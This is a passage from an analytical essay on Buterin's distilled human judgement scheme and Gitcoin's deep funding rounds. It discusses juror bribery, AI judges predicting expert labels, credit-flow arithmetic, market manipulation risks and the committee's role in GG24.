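Buterin's real-world example is the rule of law. A legislature doesn't normally vote to give a named company $200 million. It passes general rules, which other people interpret, so a corrupt legislator has less to sell. Legal scholars and economists have made similar arguments. Vermeule's *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (2001) uses the term "veil rule" for a rule that curbs self-interest by leaving decision-makers uncertain about who will gain. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals*, discussing work by Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, explains that the same uncertainty helps people agree on rules.

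Diffusion protects a group from someone who buys one answer, but not from someone who picks the jurors. If all 50 comparisons of A with B come from people chosen because they like A, A's share goes back up to 17%. Bribers may therefore target jury selection, just as lobbyists work on the wording of general laws. Drawing jurors by lot would help, but somebody would still have to decide who is eligible.

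Confusion is weaker in Buterin's scheme than in cryptography. A good cipher stays hard to break even for someone who knows how it works, but anyone with the lists and the formula can simulate different jury answers and see who gains. The group can keep the lists secret until the jury has finished, but a briber with good models could guess roughly what they contain.

Honest jurors have the same difficulty seeing where their answers will send money, and usually have fewer resources to work it out. A juror who thinks A deserves more credit may not realise that saying so will also send money to C, whereas a member of an ordinary budget committee can see what each vote pays for.

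### What the jury can check

ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* (2025) reports that Sreeram Kannan, founder of the blockchain project EigenLayer, criticised conditional markets in September 2025, arguing that "the best thing to fund" has no correct answer, even in the future. Distilled human judgement partly addresses this objection, because solvers predict what the jury would say and the group can check their predictions by asking the jury. But matching the jury doesn't prove that a list is right, in the way that checking a sudoku solution does, because the jury itself may be wrong.

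How much this matters depends on the question. *Distilled human judgment reifying AI alignment* suggests using the method to identify cryptocurrency accounts run by bots, and to predict which social media posts will receive a "community note", a correction written by other users. Whether a bot runs an account is a matter of fact, and whether a post has received a note is usually clear within a couple of days. Better evidence could show that the jury was wrong about a bot, but there may be no standard beyond the jury's own opinion for judging how it divides credit for a project.

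Solvers have an incentive to predict the jurors' habits as well as their values. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Anas noticed that the jury's app pre-filled suggested weights. Anas expected most jurors to change only a few of these weights, and so treated them as the strongest clue to the jury's answers. That was a sensible way to compete, but it has little to do with which projects deserve money.

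Replacing the jury with a panel of AIs would be worse. *Who can we trust?* (2026), a study of how to combine the verdicts of AI judges, notes that without trusted answers for comparison, nobody can tell a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority. Buterin likewise holds that a group has to start from some signal it trusts, which should realistically be a human jury helped by language models.

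Help from AI assistants could make the jury less independent. If the assistants share a bias with the solvers' models, the jury will tend to confirm it. The risk is practical: *Lessons from Building Verdict* describes an AI-based model that its author built to help jurors vote in a deep funding round. Jurors could reduce the risk by recording their own answers before they see the AI's.

### Can AIs predict expert judgement?

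The scheme depends on AIs predicting what careful people would say about questions those people haven't answered. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) tested this on AI-written answers about the news. They interviewed senior experts about how they judge such answers and turned the experts' reasoning into written standards. Two other experts applied the standards independently, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The team then adjusted an AI judge to reproduce the experts' labels and tested it on about 100 to 160 new items per task.

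| Task | Agreement between two experts (α) | AI judge against the settled labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source, in six categories | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Political lean of answers that aren't neutral | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Krippendorff's α is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. F1 combines how often the judge's labels are right with what share of the correct labels it finds, and its maximum is also 1. The two columns use different scales, so the table doesn't show that the AI agrees with the experts more than the experts agree with each other. The experts agreed least about political lean, where α fell just short of the team's minimum of 0.67. Jurors may disagree at least as much about credit for a shared project, and no solver can reliably predict a jury whose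 members disagree.

Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to devise their own ratings of sources without seeing any expert labels. The expert-guided judge scored 0.79 for agreeing with the experts about which sources were bad, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Codex scored 0.30 and Claude Code 0.03. This supports Buterin's view that human input can do much to steer a capable AI, and suggests that the AI won't find the experts' standards by itself.

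The judge did much worse on whole answers. When it ranked them by the overall quality of their sources, the correlation with the experts' ranking was only 0.37, though this was still higher than the two coding agents' 0.14 and 0.16. A funding jury asks for overall judgements of this sort. The experts also supplied far more than Buterin's 100 answers. The team adjusted the source judge on about 230 labelled items and drew the judge's standards from several hundred hours of interviews across several fields.

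The study doesn't test the open market, because one team built one judge, and nobody competed with it for a reward or wrote material designed to fool it. All the authors are affiliated with Forum AI, which developed the method. They leave open whether another panel of equally qualified experts would have set materially different targets. In a funding round, a different panel could change which projects get the money.

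## Deep funding, the version tried with real money

Deep funding uses distilled human judgement to decide how much of the credit for a project belongs to each project it builds on. A donor who wants to support Ethereum might be willing to pay the maintainers of a cryptographic library that its software needs, but has probably never heard of them. Buterin would like the donor to pay Ethereum and let a fixed rule pass part of the money to the library, and part of the library's share to the projects it builds on.

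### How credit flows

The rule needs a graph in which each project is a point and each arrow carries a share of credit. It also needs an originality score for each project, which is the share of its money that the project keeps. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, who designed a later version of deep funding, suggest that the Brave browser might score 0.2 because it is a modified copy of Chromium. Solidity, the main programming language for Ethereum, might score 0.8 because its developers try to depend on little else.

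The example in Buterin's essay traces ideas instead of software. A simulated round gives the cypherpunk movement, which promoted cryptography as a defence of privacy, 20.5% of the credit for Ethereum's philosophy. Bitcoin's monetary philosophy gets 19.5%. Both drew on libertarian thought. The cypherpunks pass on 60% of their credit, and libertarians receive 17.3% of that. Bitcoin's philosophy passes on 64.8%, and libertarians receive 20.1% of that. To find the libertarians' total, the rule multiplies the shares along each path and adds the results:

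0.205 × 0.6 × 0.173 + 0.195 × 0.648 × 0.201 = 0.0213 + 0.0254 = 0.0467

Libertarians would therefore get about $4.67 of every $100 (the essay gives $4.66). The rule multiplies three estimates along each path, so errors compound. If all three are 1.5 times too high, the result is about 3.4 times too high.

### What the first jurors did

Between 24 December 2024 and 31 March 2025, 51 jurors made 611 comparisons of the kind Buterin had suggested, choosing the more valuable of two projects and saying how many times more valuable it was. When two jurors compared the same pair of projects that Ethereum uses directly, they chose the same one 63% of the time. Those projects are fairly similar in importance. Jurors agreed 89% of the time when comparing those projects' own dependencies, which range from critical libraries to minor scripting tools.

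These figures come from only 60 and 28 pairs. Random answers would agree half the time, and the 63% has a margin of error of about ±12 points. If each pair has a right answer and each juror independently finds it with probability p, two jurors agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 63% agreement means p is about 0.75. A majority of five such jurors would be right about 90% of the time, but would take five times the work of one juror. Jurors spent a median of 2.8 minutes on each of these harder pairs, far less time than the court-like study Buterin had in mind would take.

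Allan Niemerg, who later built a new app for the jury, analysed about 650 comparisons from the first phase. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, Niemerg reports that jurors stated a median ratio of 5, while the weights that best fitted all their answers implied a median of only 1.8. Jurors also disagreed 40% of the time about which project should rank higher.

Niemerg concludes that jurors exaggerated differences by a factor of about three, but disagreement among jurors could alone produce much of this apparent exaggeration. Suppose every juror states a ratio of 5, but 72% favour project A and 28% favour project B, so that two jurors would disagree 40% of the time. The average of the log-ratios is (0.72 − 0.28) × ln 5, or 0.71, which corresponds to a ratio of about 2. The fitted weights would look moderate even if every juror had reported an honest opinion.

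One juror rated Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing Ethereum programs. After Niemerg reconciled this answer with the others, Solidity stood to get roughly a quarter of the money. The juror may not have wanted that, and the app didn't show jurors how their answers would affect the funding. The organisers considered asking jurors only which project was more valuable. They kept the ratios because they feared the money would otherwise spread too evenly, which would reward projects for splitting their code into several repositories.

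Published counts of the comparisons differ mainly because they cover different parts of the data. The 611 consist of 402 comparisons between projects that Ethereum uses directly and 209 between those projects' dependencies. Collection continued after March, and the organisers later reported a total of 700 in *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. They told a reader that 628 were public and that 407 had been used for training and public scoring, while others decided the final ranking and more were still in reserve. One contestant's *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* uses only the 374 comparisons between the 45 repositories in the contest. The figure of 51 jurors may count some people twice, because it adds 30 at one level to 21 at the other. Niemerg counts about 45.

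### From a contest to a market

In 2025 the organisers ran a trial in which solvers predicted the jury's weights for those 45 repositories. The Ethereum Foundation provided $25,000 for the contest, according to *Gitcoin OSS Domain*. Solvers submitted 30 entries, and the organisers write that they used the winning list to divide funds between the repositories. But they also call the next round the first to distribute money this way, so it is unclear how much projects received from the trial.

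At the same time, traders bet over $10,000 in a market that paid out according to the jury's answers. The organisers supplied about $44,000 of liquidity, which let people trade at any time without waiting for a partner, and recovered about $38,000. They treat the $6,000 loss as the cost of the information. The loss is mildly encouraging, because automatic trading rules of this kind generally lose money to traders only when the trades leave prices closer to the final result. But solvers could study many of the jury's comparisons before betting, and the trial doesn't show that the market predicted better than the contest.

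Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta gave several reasons for moving to a market. A solver in a contest can enter many lists and win with whichever happens to fit, whereas each bet in a market puts money at risk. Solvers can also bet only on the repositories they understand, and the organisers can repeat the market without rebuilding a contest each time. The organisers don't need to offer prizes, although somebody still has to supply the liquidity and bear its losses.

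Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta also hope that a market will correct the jury's biases. Suppose the jury's estimate of a repository's share is its true share w plus a bias b. A trader who knew both would bid w + b. They argue that if the organisers keep the jurors' identities secret, traders can't predict b and will bid w. But keeping names secret hides only individual jurors' quirks. Solvers had hundreds of earlier answers and knew what the new app showed jurors, so they could estimate biases that most jurors share. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, one solver's model for predicting how jurors would divide credit among dependencies got 60% of its predictive power from the order in which an AI had already ranked those dependencies.

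Contests continued as a way to find good solvers, and one showed why a jury must keep some answers secret. A contestant called Achankun had spent months reducing an error score from 0.43 to 0.26. On 3 June 2026, the organisers published jury weights for 50 of the 98 repositories in the new round. Achankun explains in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that copying those weights and giving the other 48 repositories almost nothing cut the error to about 0.00000000005 and took first place on the public leaderboard. Nobody would want to divide money that way. The organisers had held back other answers for the final ranking.

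### The $350,000 round

Gitcoin, an organisation that funds open-source software, allotted $350,000 to deep funding in its 24th grants round, GG24. Market prices determine how the 98 repositories share the money, how much each one keeps and how its dependencies divide the rest. In the operators' example, go-ethereum, one of the main programs that run the Ethereum network, would receive $35,000 if its weight were 0.1, and with an originality score of 0.8 it would keep $28,000 of that and pass $7,000 to its dependencies. At the time of the status report, the two highest weights were 3.3% for Foundry, a toolkit for programmers, which would receive about $11,600, and 3.1% for go-ethereum, which would receive about $10,900. An equal split would give each repository about $3,600.

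By then the jury had supplied about 500 judgements. About 200 compared the 98 repositories with each other, 50 concerned originality, and 240 concerned dependencies. There are 4,753 possible pairs of repositories, and the average repository appeared in only four comparisons. Solvers had placed $1,500 in trades, less than half a percent of the money at stake.

The low trading volume also weakens the protection against manipulation. The operators argue that a project that buys its own tokens to raise its price will lose money to better-informed traders. If it pushes its originality price to $1 and the jury later sets it at 0.8, it loses up to 20 cents on each token. But in the go-ethereum example, the project would also keep the $7,000 meant for its dependencies. It would have to buy at least 35,000 tokens, for at least $28,000, before its losses cancelled that gain. Other traders could hardly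 sell it that many when all trades came to $1,500. Gitcoin's rules allow a juror's judgement to override the price when manipulation is suspected or volatility is high, but someone still has to decide what looks suspicious.

Finding jurors was harder than building the app for them. Niemerg launched the new app publicly in December 2025, and Buterin shared the announcement. About 50 people logged in, and roughly 20 finished the full process. The operators also count 50 evaluators, which may include people who answered only a few questions. Most of the data came from people Devansh Mehta, the programme's leader, had contacted personally. The best answers about dependencies came from meetings in which Mehta went through the questions with a project's maintainers.

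Niemerg thinks the main obstacle is motivation, since jurors get little beyond recognition. The proposed remedy would require each of the 98 repositories to supply at least one juror before it can receive money. That would bring in people who know the software well, but all of them would have a stake in the result. In Li's study of medical grants, such reviewers' knowledge slightly outweighed their bias, but they were not competing for the same money, so bias could have a larger effect here.

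The operators planned to end the round when Gitcoin's next round, GG25, finished, and then publish the jurors' answers, settle the bets and set each repository's share. As of December 2026, there seems to be no public announcement that the money has gone out. When it does, about 3,000 repositories will be able to claim a share, and the operators don't know how many will.

### Who steered

The jurors had less control than the steering-wheel slogan implies. Anyone with an ENS name, a readable name registered on Ethereum, could submit judgements, but a committee of three chose which ones counted. The members were Mehta, Andrew Coathup and Conor Svenson, and two of them could appoint a new member. The operators wanted to keep only answers with strong explanations. They called the committee a stopgap, acknowledged that it "holds significant power" and asked for suggestions.

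A filter makes sense when anyone can sign up, but with about four comparisons per repository, rejecting even one can noticeably change a project's share. The committee's members were also close to some of the recipients. Coathup and Svenson came from the Dev Tools Guild, whose repositories were in the trial, and the organisers had added deep funding's own repository so that the scheme could help pay for itself. There is no evidence that anyone misused this position. Still, strangers would find it easier to trust a committee with no ties to the recipients, and it could publish each rejected answer with a reason.

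A model chose most of the new entrants. The organisers carried over 44 repositories from the trial without further checks and gathered 201 new candidates. The winning model from the trial picked the top 80, and the organisers removed those that had been inactive for three months or described themselves as apps, leaving 53. Deep funding's own repository brought the total to 98. The organisers did not want a few people to control who could take part, because an earlier round run by others had caused a dispute by excluding genuine applicants. However, the model's success in the trial was on 45 established repositories, and no jury checked the 121 candidates it rejected.

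The same model also set the starting prices for the 98 repositories. Niemerg notes that sensible starting prices reduce the organisers' losses and give reasonable results even if few people trade. Few people had traded by the time of the status report, and unless trading increased a great deal afterwards, the final shares will probably stay close to that one model's list. The model was selected using the jury's earlier answers, which is an important difference from simply appointing an AI. But if the shares do stay close to its list, the competition between AIs that Buterin wanted will have had little effect on this round's money.

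AI also influenced the jurors. For each pair, the app showed a summary of both projects and a suggested winner and ratio. Jurors liked the summaries, which helped them judge projects they barely knew. Earlier jurors had no sense of what a reasonable ratio was, so Niemerg offered the suggestions as a reference point that jurors could accept or reject.

Both features relied on an existing ranking. Niemerg had given the model that wrote the summaries each project's rank, to keep it from describing every project in the same promotional language. The suggestions came from weights that David Gasquez had produced, and Niemerg told the model to disagree with them less than 10% of the time. Gasquez also competed to predict the jury's answers. The weights appear to have been public, so other solvers could use them too. But a solver might agree with the jury partly because both had followed the same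 ranking. The organisers could measure this effect by hiding the suggestions from a random half of the jurors and comparing the two groups' answers.

For dependencies, the AI's help was closer to what Buterin had imagined. In the first phase, maintainers had to compare important libraries with trivial tools from long lists. Niemerg had an AI inspect how each repository used its dependencies, which cut the 13,099 listed links to 5,314 for about $10–15. The new app then showed maintainers a table prefilled with suggested weights. According to Niemerg, several maintainers found that the AI had correctly identified the three to five most important dependencies in nearly every case, and they typically corrected four to seven entries. One raised a dependency's weight because of upcoming work that the AI didn't know about. It is hard to tell how many of the unchanged entries the maintainers had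 checked.

### Buterin's verdict

Buterin's reassessment followed a report on a separate experiment. In spring 2025, solvers had 36 hours to predict how $1.5 million would be divided in Gitcoin's 23rd grants round. Eleven submitted valid models, according to the *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*, and the best had an error of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for random guessing. The models predicted the results of a funding round, which depend partly on how many donors a project can attract, rather than a jury's judgement. The best models also used data from past rounds, so copying the previous round's results would have been a harder baseline to beat than random guessing.

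In March 2026, Buterin responded to the retrospective on social media. Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win* reports that he still liked deep funding's emphasis on merit and thought it used AI in a way that preserved human agency. But he found that its design had a "stable era" feel and needed to suit a "chaotic era". According to Coinlive, he meant by "stable era" that deep funding tries to build one large social tool on settled principles of justice and relies on broad agreement to fund it.

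The discussion under the retrospective supports his point about funding. One reader asked whether anybody would pay for simulated rounds, and the reply admitted that "the funding spigots have run dry". The reply also suggested producing several lists and letting each funder choose one, which would require less agreement. The retrospective acknowledges that funders may pick the list that favours their associates. Funders may be entitled to do that with their own money, but a DAO spending its members' money would again be open to capture.

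Buterin has also proposed personal AI "shadows" that would vote on people's behalf. A group would no longer need to persuade busy experts to answer questions, and each person could have a different AI. Niemerg tried something similar while building the app by asking a language model to imitate the ten most active jurors. The imitations tended to choose whichever project came first and to default to round ratios such as 5, so Niemerg used Gasquez's weights instead. Newer models with more information about each person should do better, but shadows that run on the same model would still share faults like these.
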